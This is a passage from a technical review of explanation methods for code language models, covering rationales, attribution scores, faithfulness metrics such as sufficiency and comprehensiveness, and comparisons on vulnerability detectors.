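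Merging outcomes can never raise entropy, however, and almost always lowers it. For example, four equally frequent tokens, `for`, `while`, `(` and `)`, have an entropy of 2 bits. Sorting them into loops and punctuation lowers it to 1 bit. Pairing `for` with `(` and `while` with `)` also lowers it to 1 bit, though these groups are meaningless. Putting all four tokens into one group lowers the entropy to zero, the largest possible drop, but the group no longer distinguishes any of them. The drop measures only the information lost about which token within a group occurred.

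A fair test would compare the real categories with random groups of the same sizes. If the random groups lowered entropy just as much, the drop would be no evidence for the categories. Even a larger drop with the real categories might only mean that common tokens tend to share a category. A more direct test would check whether the source category helps predict the target category more than random groups do. Khati and colleagues report neither test.

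The entropy values are also too high to be based on category frequencies, which is how the paper describes them. Thirty categories allow at most log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits, and the counts in the frequency table give only about 3.0. An entropy of 9.74 bits requires at least 855 outcomes. The token figures are too high as well. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows at most 15.6 bits, while 20.89 bits requires about 1.9 million outcomes.

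The researchers may have counted pairs of source and target categories. Thirty categories form 900 pairs, which allow at most 9.81 bits, but three of the four reported values are slightly higher. The earlier version mentions four more categories, including "indentation" and "unknown", and 34 categories would allow 10.17 bits. But values close to this limit would require nearly equal frequencies, and the actual frequencies are very unequal. The entropy of the pairs also cannot exceed the sum of the source and target entropies. For the code-only prompts, the source entropy would be roughly 3 bits and the target entropy at most 5.1.

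The figures would fit better if the researchers used the probabilities in the category table instead of counts. Many cells in that table have similar values, so treating them as a distribution over about 1,000 outcomes could give an entropy of nearly 10 bits. That would measure how evenly the table is filled, not how predictable the rationales are. This is a guess, and the researchers don't specify what they counted.

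### The survey

The researchers also tested CodeQ in a user study. Of the 86 people they contacted, 37 gave valid responses (15 researchers and 22 students). All participants saw the same ten examples, five Python completions and five Java tests. For each one, they marked the input tokens they thought were responsible for a given output token, then saw CodeQ's explanation and rated it.

The researchers compared the marked tokens with the rationales using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of tokens the two sets share by the number of distinct tokens across both. The average was 0.306 for test generation and 0.074 for code completion, which is close to the score for two sets of seven tokens that share one (1/13, or 0.077). After seeing the rationales, 53.6% of participants agreed with those for completion and 62% with those for tests.

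Khati and colleagues conclude that the model reasons very differently from programmers, but the low overlap could have other causes. Eight of the ten examples were wrong predictions, and a programmer asked to justify an error may have no sensible token to point to. Code also repeats names. If a participant marks `height` in the parameter list and the search selects a later `height`, the two choices don't overlap, although they express the same idea.

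The conclusion also depends on the rationales being faithful, which Palacio and colleagues state as an assumption of the comparison. If greedy search adds distractors, the overlap will be low even if the model used exactly the tokens that people chose. The researchers give no figure for how well participants agreed with one another, which would show how much overlap to expect.

The ratings were more favourable. Most participants found the explanations informative (78% for completion, 79% for tests), but fewer found the diagrams easy to read (52% and 59%). Most also thought CodeQ could be useful for fine-tuning a model (89%) and for inferring causal relationships between input and output (81%). Rationales give only limited support for inferring causal relationships, because tokens that are sufficient for a prediction may not be necessary for it.

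The earlier version also includes reliability ratings, which the final paper leaves out. In that version, 54% of participants considered CodeQ mostly reliable for completion and 68% for tests, but only 38% for predictions in general.

Khati and colleagues describe the survey as exploratory and acknowledge that it had no baseline method. They point to comments from participants who liked the categories and considered token-level methods too fine-grained. But participants did not rate SHAP scores or randomly chosen tokens on the same examples, so nobody knows whether those would have seemed less informative. The survey also measured opinions about ten fixed examples and did not test whether CodeQ helps anyone find a bug or improve a model.

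### Aggregating attribution scores

Khati and colleagues build on rationales because they think SHAP requires too much computation for large evaluations and gradient scores are too sensitive to small changes in the input. They also argue that high attention does not show that a token caused the prediction, and that existing methods explain only single predictions. The last objection would also apply to LIME.

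The criticism of attention is well supported, and short rationales do need less computation than KernelSHAP. But the CodeQ paper describes its own search as computationally costly and does not test whether rationales stay the same under small edits. Its last objection applies equally to rationales, which also explain one prediction at a time. CodeQ's global view comes from the mapping and reduction steps, which work on any matrix that links input tokens to output tokens.

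Other researchers have combined scores in similar ways. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) averaged CodeBERT's attention over a large collection of programs and compared categories of statements, such as assignments and returns. *LEANCODE* refined this by averaging within each category of statement, and found the lowest attention for `break`, `case` and `continue`. Walker and Ewetz averaged the scores between the tokens of two sentences to get one score for the pair, which is CodeQ's mapping with sentences in place of categories. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* scored tokens with integrated gradients and mapped the highest-scoring ones to clusters found in the model's representations, so the researchers didn't have to choose categories in advance.

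Some summaries by category measure only a model's confidence. *Protocode* (2025) describes ASTrust, which averages a model's confidence in the tokens it generates within each of eight syntax categories. These averages can show that a model has low confidence when it writes loops, but not which parts of the prompt it relied on.

The invented attribution scores for the area function show how easily the mapping carries over:

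| Category | Tokens | Sum of scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | `␣area`, `width`, `␣height`, `␣width` | 0.62 | 0.155 |
| Operators | `␣*` | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| Punctuation | `(`, `,`, `):` | 0.04 | 0.013 |
| Keywords | `def`, `␣return` | 0.02 | 0.010 |

The sums add up to 0.84, so grouping preserves completeness. Identifiers contribute almost four times as much as operators in total, but the single operator scores slightly higher than the average identifier. As with lines of code, the choice of summary can change the ranking, and positive and negative scores can cancel out. Rationales avoid this cancellation because they record only which tokens the search selected.

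Aggregating explanations makes it possible to check for patterns that can't be seen in a single one. For example, if an `else` depended on an `if` in a comment in a third of all cases, that would be a reason to change the training data, while a single case would only be a curiosity. Vitale and colleagues suggest similar uses for FeatureSHAP, such as finding which part of a standard prompt a model consistently relies on, or comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. Averaging over many programs also reduces random noise from the individual explanations.

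Aggregating rationales over many programs does not remove systematic errors. If greedy search tends to add a line break before it finds the relevant name, the results from 12,000 programs will show a strong preference for line breaks. Running attribution methods on the same model and prompts would help show whether codeparrot-small's apparent preference for syntax comes from the model or from the search. The comparison should use the same categories and correct for how common each one is.

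## How faithfulness is measured

A fair comparison of rationales and attribution scores requires measuring how well each identifies what the model used. Nobody knows in advance which tokens a large network relied on, so researchers usually test an explanation by changing the input. If the highlighted tokens mattered, removing them should weaken the prediction, and keeping only those tokens should preserve it.

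### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into formulas. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. For a set of selected tokens R, the formulas are:

```
sufficiency       = p(y | x) − p(y | R)
comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without R)
```

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to its original prediction y given the full input x. A low sufficiency score is good because the model loses little confidence when given only R, and a high comprehensiveness score is good because it loses a lot when R is removed. Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident on the altered input.

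The four invented probabilities from the discussion of occlusion illustrate this. The model gave "height" a probability of 0.9 with both `␣height` and `␣width` present, 0.5 with only `␣height`, and 0.1 with only `␣width` or with neither. The other eight tokens stayed in place in all four cases.

| R | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| `␣height` | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
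| `␣width` | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

By these scores, `␣height` is nearly indispensable but doesn't fully support the prediction alone. The two names have the same figures with sufficiency and comprehensiveness swapped, because keeping only R is the same as removing every other token. The sufficiency of a set therefore always equals the comprehensiveness of the remaining tokens.

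Later versions of the measure use a different scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* checks only whether the predicted label changes. With `␣height` alone, "height" still has a probability of 0.5, so it remains the top prediction unless a single other token has all of the remaining 0.5. The set passes this test even though the probability drops by 0.4.

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses differences in log-probability instead. On that scale, `␣height` has a sufficiency of 0.59 and a comprehensiveness of 2.20. Logarithms magnify changes at low probabilities, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 counts for more than a fall from 0.9 to 0.1. A few predictions that drop almost to zero can therefore dominate an average.

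### Cut-offs and curves

An attribution gives every token a score, so researchers must choose how many tokens to count as selected before applying either formula. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number of tokens that people had marked in each dataset. This is simple, but it makes a test of the model depend on how many tokens people tend to mark.

They also averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, which for a 200-token function means 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100 tokens. Few programs still parse with half their tokens missing, so the larger cut-offs probably measure how the model reacts to broken code more than how much its prediction relied on the removed tokens. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations* uses only the top one to five tokens for short texts and the top 1–5% for long ones.

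Longer selections usually do better on both criteria, so a comparison between an attribution and a rationale needs to control for size. The whole input has a sufficiency score of 0 and usually a very high comprehensiveness score, yet it explains nothing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore gives every type of explanation the same number of distinct tokens for a given input. For code, the obvious equivalent is to compare a seven-token rationale with the attribution's seven highest-scoring tokens.

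Deletion and insertion curves avoid a single cut-off. Sarpong and Commey trace them to work on images by Petsiuk and colleagues. A deletion test removes tokens from the highest-ranked downwards and records the probability after each removal. An insertion test starts from a baseline input and adds tokens in the same order. The area under each curve summarises the result, with a small area best for deletion and a large one best for insertion. These are the curves for the two names:

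| Ranking | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `␣height`, `␣width` | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| `␣width`, `␣height` | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.3 |

The ranking that starts with `␣height` scores better on both tests. Averaging comprehensiveness over many cut-offs gives almost the same information, since it measures the area above the deletion curve. All these tests use only the order of the tokens, so occlusion scores of 0.8 and 0.4 get the same result as Shapley values of 0.6 and 0.2, although the occlusion scores count part of the effect twice.

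### Fidelity

Studies of vulnerability detectors often report "fidelity", which has no single formula. Many detectors represent a program as a graph, and research on graph networks commonly uses two versions. Fidelity+ is the loss after removing the selected parts, which corresponds to comprehensiveness, and fidelity− is the loss after keeping only those parts, which corresponds to sufficiency. Other researchers use "fidelity" to mean how closely a simple model built from the scores matches the real model on similar inputs.

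In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied ten explanation methods to seven detectors and found that fidelity varied considerably between detectors and datasets. They also measured the share of flaw-triggering lines that each explanation covered. For one method on one detector, fidelity was 74–92% while coverage was only 7–64%.

An explanation can have high fidelity but low coverage because the detector may rely on harmless lines, as in the `strcpy` example. Cheng and colleagues found that irrelevant text could change the detectors' predictions, but they also blamed the explanation methods for selecting unimportant features.

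### Tests with known evidence

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of ground-truth explanations by adding text whose role they know. A distractor test adds text that should not affect the prediction. The score is the share of the rationale, or of the total attribution, that falls on the added text.

Walker and Ewetz inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of maths problems. Their measure counts how many of the real sentences receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. With four real sentences, that range is 12.5% to 37.5%. This assumes that the model relies about equally on every real sentence, which is inferred from the maths problem rather than from evidence about the model. Source code has more realistic distractors, such as an unused variable or a commented-out line.

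A distractor test is valid only if the model ignores the distractor. Vitale and colleagues ensured this by keeping only prompts whose output stayed the same. Bastings and colleagues instead plant a shortcut, a token that decides the label, then confirm that the trained model uses it and check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. Sarpong and Commey value the controlled evidence this provides but warn that the planted shortcut must resemble the problem a developer is looking for. A single planted token, for example, is much simpler than a bug that depends on two distant lines.

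In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored features inside GPT-2 instead of input tokens. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, attribution scores identified the changed features fairly well (0.79, where 0.5 is chance). But when they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the scores performed close to chance (0.52).

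The same difficulty may affect token-level explanations of code, because many security flaws consist of a missing check. A function without a bounds check contains no token for that check, so removing or keeping tokens can't show that the detector's prediction depends on its absence. Adding the check and rerunning the detector could show this.

Researchers can also divide the size of a rationale, |R|, by the size of the smallest possible one, |S*|. For the area function, greedy search found a rationale of three tokens when two were enough, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio measures the quality of the search, not whether the model used the tokens. Finding S* requires an exhaustive search, which is practical only for very short rationales.

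### Criteria that favour a method

Some methods pass a test because they optimise the same quantity the test measures. Greedy rationalization stops when the original prediction is the most probable, so a completed rationale always passes the yes-or-no sufficiency test. DeYoung and colleagues consider a model faithful by design if it predicts only from selected words, and they report no sufficiency or comprehensiveness scores for such models.

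Occlusion has a similar advantage in deletion tests. If the test removes tokens in the same way as occlusion, the comprehensiveness of a single token equals its occlusion score, so no other ranking can do better at a cut-off of one token. The advantage may not hold for larger sets, because occlusion can give every copy of a repeated token a score of zero. Integrated gradients and Shapley values automatically pass any test of completeness.

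Infidelity, a measure that Sarpong and Commey attribute to Yeh and colleagues, shows how much the choice of test matters. It is the average squared difference between the change that the scores predict and the change that occurs:

```
infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²
```

The next table applies it to three sets of scores for `␣height` and `␣width`. The last column has the scores with the smallest average error over all three removals.

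| Removed | Actual drop | Occlusion (0.8, 0.4) | Shapley (0.6, 0.2) | Best fit (0.67, 0.27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `␣height` | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| `␣width` | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| **Infidelity, single removals** | | 0 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| **Infidelity, all three** | | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.018 |

Occlusion has no error if the test removes one token at a time, and Shapley values have no error if it removes only both tokens together. When the test includes all three removals, the best-fit scores have the lowest error because they are calculated to minimise it.

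Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* that any test based on artificial inputs can be turned into an explanation method by choosing the scores that do best on it. If the test adds random noise and measures squared error, the best scores come from a form of LIME, which approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks. If the test replaces features with their average values and weights the combinations in a particular way, the best scores are those of SHAP. Such a test can reveal a poor approximation, but it can't show that LIME's objective is better than SHAP's.

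An alternative, AXE, uses only the model's predictions on real inputs. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the data points most similar to the input on those features, and checks whether the model gave them the same prediction as the input. The evaluation used models altered to hide their reliance on race or sex from LIME or SHAP. AXE scored explanations naming the hidden feature above misleading ones in all ten cases. A test that changed the highest-ranked features failed to do so in three cases, and one that changed the lowest-ranked features failed in seven.

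However, AXE measures how well features predict the model's output, so it could give a high score to a feature that is only correlated with the one the model uses. Rawal and colleagues also developed it for tabular data, where every data point has the same features. Programs don't share a fixed set of features, so a version for code would first need a way to match tokens between programs.

Agreement between methods cannot replace these tests, because methods that share assumptions can be wrong in the same way. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's main comparison, three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but at no more than 0.28 with the measured effect of changing a feature.

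A more basic check replaces the model's parameters with random values. The explanation should then change, because the randomized model has learned nothing. If it still highlights function names, it reflects the program rather than the model. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative.

### Sufficient but not comprehensive

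Repeated evidence can give a rationale a score of 0 on both criteria, which is good for sufficiency but poor for comprehensiveness. In the earlier example of a function that contains `height` twice, the probability of "height" was 0.9 with either copy or both, and 0.1 with neither:

| R | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of `height` | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Both copies | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

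A search for the smallest sufficient set will always stop at one copy of a repeated name, because a second isn't needed. The set's comprehensiveness then depends on how often the programmer wrote the name as well as on how the model works. DeYoung and colleagues accept that rationales may be sufficient without being comprehensive, and for some of their datasets they asked people to mark all the evidence, not just enough of it.

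High sufficiency with low comprehensiveness can also have a more worrying cause than repetition. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which studies explanations in English of predictions about text in other languages, treats this combination as a sign of a neat summary that doesn't reflect the cues the model used. For code, a developer can check for repetition by removing every copy of the selected name at once. If comprehensiveness rises from 0 to 0.8, repetition explains the low score. If it stays at 0, the model has other evidence for its prediction and may not have used the name at all.

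### The out-of-distribution objection

Most of these tests run the model on programs with tokens removed, so, like occlusion, they can give it out-of-distribution inputs. A high comprehensiveness score may therefore reflect damage to the input, an objection that Sarpong and Commey attribute to Hooker and colleagues.

A vulnerability detector might label any malformed program as safe. Removing one closing brace from a vulnerable function could then lower the probability of "vulnerable" from 0.9 to 0.1, which gives the brace a comprehensiveness of 0.8. The prediction does depend on the brace, but so would the prediction for any other vulnerable function, so the brace doesn't explain what made this one look vulnerable. Comparing the result with random deletions, as DeYoung and colleagues do, helps only partly, because a method that tends to select brackets will break the syntax of more programs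 than one that tends to select names.

Hooker and colleagues' ROAR (remove and retrain) test removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset and trains a new model on what remains. If the ranking is good, this should reduce accuracy more than removing features at random. A related test, KAR (keep and retrain), keeps only the top-ranked features and checks whether a new model can still learn the task. In both tests, the new model is evaluated on the kind of incomplete inputs it was trained on.

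Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible criteria, but the amount of training it requires has limited it to small experiments. Testing four methods and a random ranking at five cut-offs takes 25 training runs, not counting repeats. The new models may also work differently from the original. If a detector relied on function names and all the names were removed, a new detector might learn to predict the same labels from the comments. Accuracy would hardly fall, even if the explanation had correctly identified the names as what the original detector used. The gaps left by removed code can also reveal the label. If a method removes `strcpy` mostly from vulnerable functions, the new model can learn that a gap in that position means "vulnerable".

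**Compatibility training.** Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models on fragments for use with rationales, and the same approach suits these tests. One round of training is enough for every method and cut-off, but it must include fragments as short as the rationales and as long as the inputs in a deletion test. As with rationales, the results describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

**Agreement and validity.** *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the company Guide Labs, builds this requirement into its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a given set of interventions, such as masking a token, if it meets two conditions:

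- **Agreement:** The scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a tolerance ξ, so that |actual change − predicted change| ≤ ξ. The paper measures the change in the output's logit.
- **Validity:** The model's training covered those interventions.

By this definition, gradients generally fail on agreement, because the slope at one point may not predict the effect of removing a whole token. Occlusion and SHAP fail on validity when their replacement values are unlike the inputs the model was trained on. Guide Labs' own model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked tokens, so a mask is a normal part of its input.

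Agreement also depends on which interventions are included. Occlusion scores match the effect of removing one token because they are calculated by removing that token and measuring the effect. The definition requires a prediction made without running the model on the altered input, so only removing combinations of tokens tests the scores. In the infidelity example, occlusion predicts a drop of 1.2 for removing both names, but the actual drop is 0.8, so the scores would fail at any tolerance below 0.4 on the probability scale.

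The definition makes a claim of faithfulness more specific, since a developer must state the interventions and the tolerance. But it doesn't help to test most existing code-completion models, which were not trained on masked code. Complete programs with one valid change, such as a different operator, would be more familiar to these models, although they test the effect of replacing code rather than removing it.

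### Generated text and generated code

The formulas assume a single label or next token whose probability the model can report. A coding assistant may write a whole function, and an altered prompt may lead to a different function that is just as good. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, therefore measure how much of the original output y survives:

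```
sufficiency       S = F(output generated from R, y)
comprehensiveness C = F(output generated from x without R, y)
faithfulness gap    = S − C
```

R is now a set of sentences from the prompt, and y is one or more sentences of the output. F is high when the new output preserves y, so a good explanation has a high S and a low C, the reverse of the directions in ERASER. Rezaee and colleagues tried three versions of F:

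- **Entailment:** Another model judges whether the new text implies the original sentence.
- **Similarity:** The score is the highest similarity in meaning between the original sentence and any sentence in the new text.
- **Likelihood:** The model gives the probability of the original sentence after the altered prompt, on a scale from 0 (an empty prompt) to 1 (the full prompt).

They prefer entailment to likelihood, which they consider circular for methods that calculate their scores from the same probabilities. Their results give another reason to be cautious about likelihood. On biographies written from lists of facts, a program that only matched words in the prompt and the output, without using the model, had the largest gap by likelihood but not by entailment. Word matching may be a reasonable explanation when the task is to restate facts, but it would be a poor guide to code that reuses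 a name for a different purpose.

Comprehensiveness is also limited here because a model can produce familiar text from memory. An assistant may write a standard sorting function even after someone removes the sentence that asked for one ascending list, in which case no choice of R would score well.

Walker and Ewetz adapted the deletion curve in a similar way. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and recorded the probability of the original output at each step. These tokens normally mark the end of a text, so a prompt with several in the middle is itself out of distribution.

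With code, researchers can also check whether the altered input still parses and whether the new program works. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) counts generated code as sufficient if it parses, contains no unfinished statements and passes all the provided tests. It uses this standard to judge whether a model can stop generating early, not to judge explanations. The table separates measures that researchers have tried from suggestions for extending them.

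| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Probability of the original output after removing parts of the prompt | Tried on general text by Walker and Ewetz and by Rezaee and colleagues |
| Similarity between the new and original code | Tried by Vitale and colleagues, with CodeBLEU |
| Only altered inputs that parse or compile | Tried in program reduction by Rabin and colleagues and by Suneja and colleagues |
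| Comparison with random deletions that damage the syntax equally | Suggestion |
| Change in the share of generated programs that pass their tests | Suggestion |
| Change in what the generated program does on a fixed set of inputs | Suggestion |

Comparing R with random deletions that cause similar damage would address the problem of the closing brace. If removing R breaks the program, the controls should be other sets of the same size whose removal also breaks it. Only the drop in the prediction beyond that caused by the controls would count as evidence for R.

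The formulas also apply to test results. Suppose an assistant generates 20 programs from each version of a prompt, and 16 pass from the full prompt, 14 from R alone and 3 from the prompt without R. Sufficiency is then 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. Harmless changes such as a renamed variable don't affect these figures, as they would a measure of similarity. But as Vitale and colleagues point out, tests are no help when the original program and the new one both fail.

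Comparing behaviour would also work for incorrect programs. A developer could run the original and new programs on the same inputs and count how often their results match. Even two programs generated from an unchanged prompt can behave differently, so the developer would need to use that rate of disagreement as a baseline.

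## Direct comparisons of the methods

Two groups of experiments apply several explanation methods to the same predictions. One compares greedy rationales with attention and gradient scores on ordinary text. The other applies scoring methods to vulnerability detectors, where past security fixes identify the faulty lines.

### Greedy rationales and six rankings

Vafa and colleagues compared greedy rationalization with three gradient scores and three attention scores. For each score, they built a rationale by adding tokens, highest-scoring first, until the model made its original prediction.

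Their main test used GPT-2 Large on 175 templated passages. Each contained a word that determined the ending and an irrelevant sentence as a distractor. In one, a traveller's flight lands in Japan, a remark in brackets describes a dream about a grandmother, and the text stops just before the name of the capital. GPT-2 predicted "Tokyo" with or without the remark. These are the results after fine-tuning on fragments:

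| Method | Average length in tokens | Length relative to the shortest possible | Rationales with no distractor token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43% |
| Attention, all layers averaged | 14.5 | 2.6 | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 | 13% |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 22.5 | 4.1 | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 | 0% |
| Attention rollout | 36.9 | 7.1 | 12% |
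| Input-times-gradient | 38.0 | 7.4 | 1% |

At least 99% of the rationales from each method contained the deciding word, so the methods differ in how many other tokens they included. The rankings gave longer rationales on the original GPT-2 (19.5 to 41.1 tokens) than on the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning did not put them at a disadvantage. Greedy rationales were still the shortest on the original model, at 13.1 tokens.

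Rationale length explains much of the last column. The Japan passage has roughly 42 tokens, 19 of them in the distractor, so any rationale of more than 23 tokens must include part of the distractor. Shorter rationales are also less likely to include a distractor token by chance. If each token in a rationale had an 11% chance of coming from the distractor, 44% of 7.1-token rationales would avoid it, compared with 14% of 16.7-token ones. These figures are close to the results for greedy search and last-layer attention. The calculation is rough because lengths varied, but it suggests that the two methods picked distractor tokens at a similar rate and that greedy search did better mostly because it stopped sooner. Attention averaged over all layers did worse than the length of its rationales would predict.

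### The stopping rule

Adding tokens until the prediction returns favors a method that chooses each token for that purpose. A ranking has to include every token above the last one needed, so a needed token in 30th place would bring in 29 others. In the area function, `␣height`, `␣*`, `␣area` and `␣width` had the highest attribution scores, in that order, while greedy search found that `␣*`, `␣height` and `␣width` were enough. If `␣area` doesn't help, the ranking still has to include it to reach `␣width`.

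The rule also makes every completed rationale sufficient, so sufficiency can't distinguish between the methods. Vafa and colleagues therefore judged faithfulness by length and distractors, but greedy search is designed to minimise length. It might be fairer to prune every method's rationale afterwards, dropping any token the prediction doesn't need. The comparison also left out occlusion, LIME and Shapley values, although occlusion is the scoring method most similar to greedy search.

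### Passages that people annotated

To test plausibility, Vafa and colleagues collected human rationales for 107 story passages from Lambada, a dataset where the last word of each passage is hard to guess without the wider context. One volunteer ranked 15 words by how much they would help someone guess the last word. Another saw these words one at a time and guessed the last word after each. The words revealed before the first correct guess, six on average, became the human rationale. Two sets of volunteers annotated 15% of the passages, and their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's κ of 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

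A similar test used 500 German sentences with English translations, in which people had marked the corresponding words. F1 combines the share of a method's chosen tokens that people had also marked with the share of people's marked tokens that the method chose. The last column shows how often the first German token a method chose was one that people had marked.

| Method | Stories: length | Stories: F1 | Translation: length | Translation: F1 | Translation: first token correct |
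|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 17.9 | 0.35 | 4.9 | 0.24 | 64% |
| Attention, all layers averaged | 48.7 | 0.28 | 10.7 | 0.15 | 66% |
| Attention, last layer | 54.6 | 0.25 | 10.8 | 0.15 | 59% |
| Gradient norm (L2) | 60.2 | 0.22 | 10.2 | 0.16 | 63% |
| Integrated gradients | 62.8 | 0.21 | 11.3 | 0.14 | 42% |
| Input-times-gradient | 68.3 | 0.21 | 13.2 | 0.12 | 40% |
| Attention rollout | 73.9 | 0.19 | – | – | – |

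Greedy rationales agreed best with human rationales on both tasks, but the stopping rule again had a large effect. If the human rationale has six tokens, a 60-token rationale that contains all of them has an F1 of only 0.18, while an 18-token one can reach 0.50.

The ranking of the methods changes when they all choose the same number of tokens. After five tokens, averaged attention matched the human rationales for the stories better than greedy search did. It was also slightly better than the other methods at choosing the first token in the translation test. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the top few tokens in the other rankings are often relevant, and that these methods do worse because they are less effective at forming sufficient sets. On this evidence, there is little reason to prefer greedy search to averaged attention for finding only the five most important tokens, although agreement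 with people doesn't show which method is more faithful.

### Two sentences joined together

Vafa and colleagues built another distractor test from translation. They took two unrelated German sentences that a small transformer had translated separately, then joined the two German sentences together and the two English translations together. A rationale for a word in one translation shouldn't need tokens from the other sentence pair, so they counted each such token in the rationale as a "crossover".

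Greedy rationales contained an average of 0.12 German crossovers, while the other methods averaged from 0.40 (gradient norms) to 6.25 (input-times-gradient). For English tokens, greedy rationales averaged 0.12 and the other methods averaged from 0.44 to 5.57.

Gradient norms did better than greedy search on one measure, with German crossover in only 6% of their rationales compared with 9%. When crossover did occur, gradient norms added about seven German tokens, while greedy search added one or two. A method with rarer but larger errors may be easier to use, since a reader is more likely to notice seven irrelevant tokens than one or two.

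The test is based on the assumption that the other sentence doesn't affect the model's predictions. The two translations were produced separately, but the rationales explain predictions on the joined text, where the extra sentence could have affected the model's output. Some crossovers into the other sentence may therefore be faithful.

### Would the results hold for code?

All these experiments used English or German prose. Khati and colleagues later applied greedy rationalization to code but did not compute attribution scores for the same predictions.

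Repeated names in code would probably widen the difference in length between rationales built from attribution scores and those found by greedy search. If six occurrences of `height` have high scores, a rationale that adds tokens in order of score includes all six before reaching the next useful token, while greedy search could add just one. The model may have used all six, so a shorter rationale would be weak evidence of greater faithfulness. Distractor tests would transfer better to code, because a researcher can add an unused function to a file and check that the prediction stays the same.

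### Ranking lines by attention

Vulnerability detectors allow a different kind of comparison because the faulty lines are known. Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022), in *LineVul*, fine-tuned CodeBERT to label C and C++ functions as vulnerable or not, then used its attention weights to point to the faulty lines. LineVul adds up the attention scores of each token over the model's 12 layers, adds up the token scores in each line, and sorts the lines from highest to lowest. (Pintore and colleagues describe it as using only the first layer.)

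The data came from BigVul, a collection of 188,636 functions from open-source projects, 10,900 of them vulnerable. LineVul found 86% of the vulnerable functions in the test set, and 97% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable (F1 of 0.91). When lines were ranked by attention, the top ten included at least one faulty line for 65% of the vulnerable functions. Five gradient and SHAP-type methods applied to the same detector reached 52–58%. With attention, a reader typically had to check one harmless line before reaching a faulty one, compared with three or four for the other methods.

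Fu and Tantithamthavorn did not compare these results with a random order, but their figures allow an estimate. Vulnerable functions contain about four faulty lines on average, and the median share of faulty lines is 7%, so a typical case might be a function of 57 lines, four of them faulty. A random order would put at least one of the four in the top ten 55% of the time, about as often as the gradient methods did. With a random order, however, the reader would typically have to check eight harmless lines before reaching a faulty one. The rankings therefore seem to contain information about where the faulty lines are, but top-ten accuracy is too lenient a test to show it well. The test is also lenient because 1,840 of the vulnerable functions have fewer than ten lines, so any ranking passes on them.

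Line length is another missing control. Summed scores favour long lines, and a line containing only a closing bracket is unlikely to be faulty. Ranking lines by length alone might therefore do fairly well without using the detector.

A model trained to find faulty lines locates them better than an explanation of a model trained to label functions. In *LocVul*, Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5 to read a vulnerable function and write out its faulty lines. When its output didn't exactly match any line in the function, they substituted the most similar one. The fine-tuned model put a faulty line in the top ten for 82.8% of functions, compared with 71.4% for their own version of LineVul's attention ranking. The mean reciprocal rank of the first faulty line was 0.79 for the fine-tuned model and 0.44 for attention.

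The two methods were closer when Kalouptsoglou and colleagues measured what share of the faulty lines in the whole test set a reviewer would find by reading 1% of the code (29.8% and 28.6%). The trained model is the better tool for a developer who wants to fix a flaw. However, it doesn't explain the detector's predictions, because it is a separate model and would select the same lines whatever the detector had based its predictions on.

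### Fidelity and coverage

Cheng and colleagues compared ten explanation methods on seven older detectors. Five of the methods were for detectors that read a program as a graph, and five were for detectors that read it as a sequence of tokens. The comparison used BigVul and synthetic programs from SARD, a US government collection of code with known flaws.

Besides fidelity (here, the drop in the probability of "vulnerable" after changing or masking the highest-scoring parts), they measured coverage, the share of the relevant code that those parts included:

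```
coverage = |highlighted parts ∩ relevant parts| / |relevant parts|
```

Coverage has two versions because the line where a flaw takes effect may not be the line that needs fixing. In one example, a program sets up a 50-character block of memory and later copies 99 characters from it into a larger block. The copying line triggers the flaw by reading past the end of the smaller block, but the fix changes the lines that set up that block.

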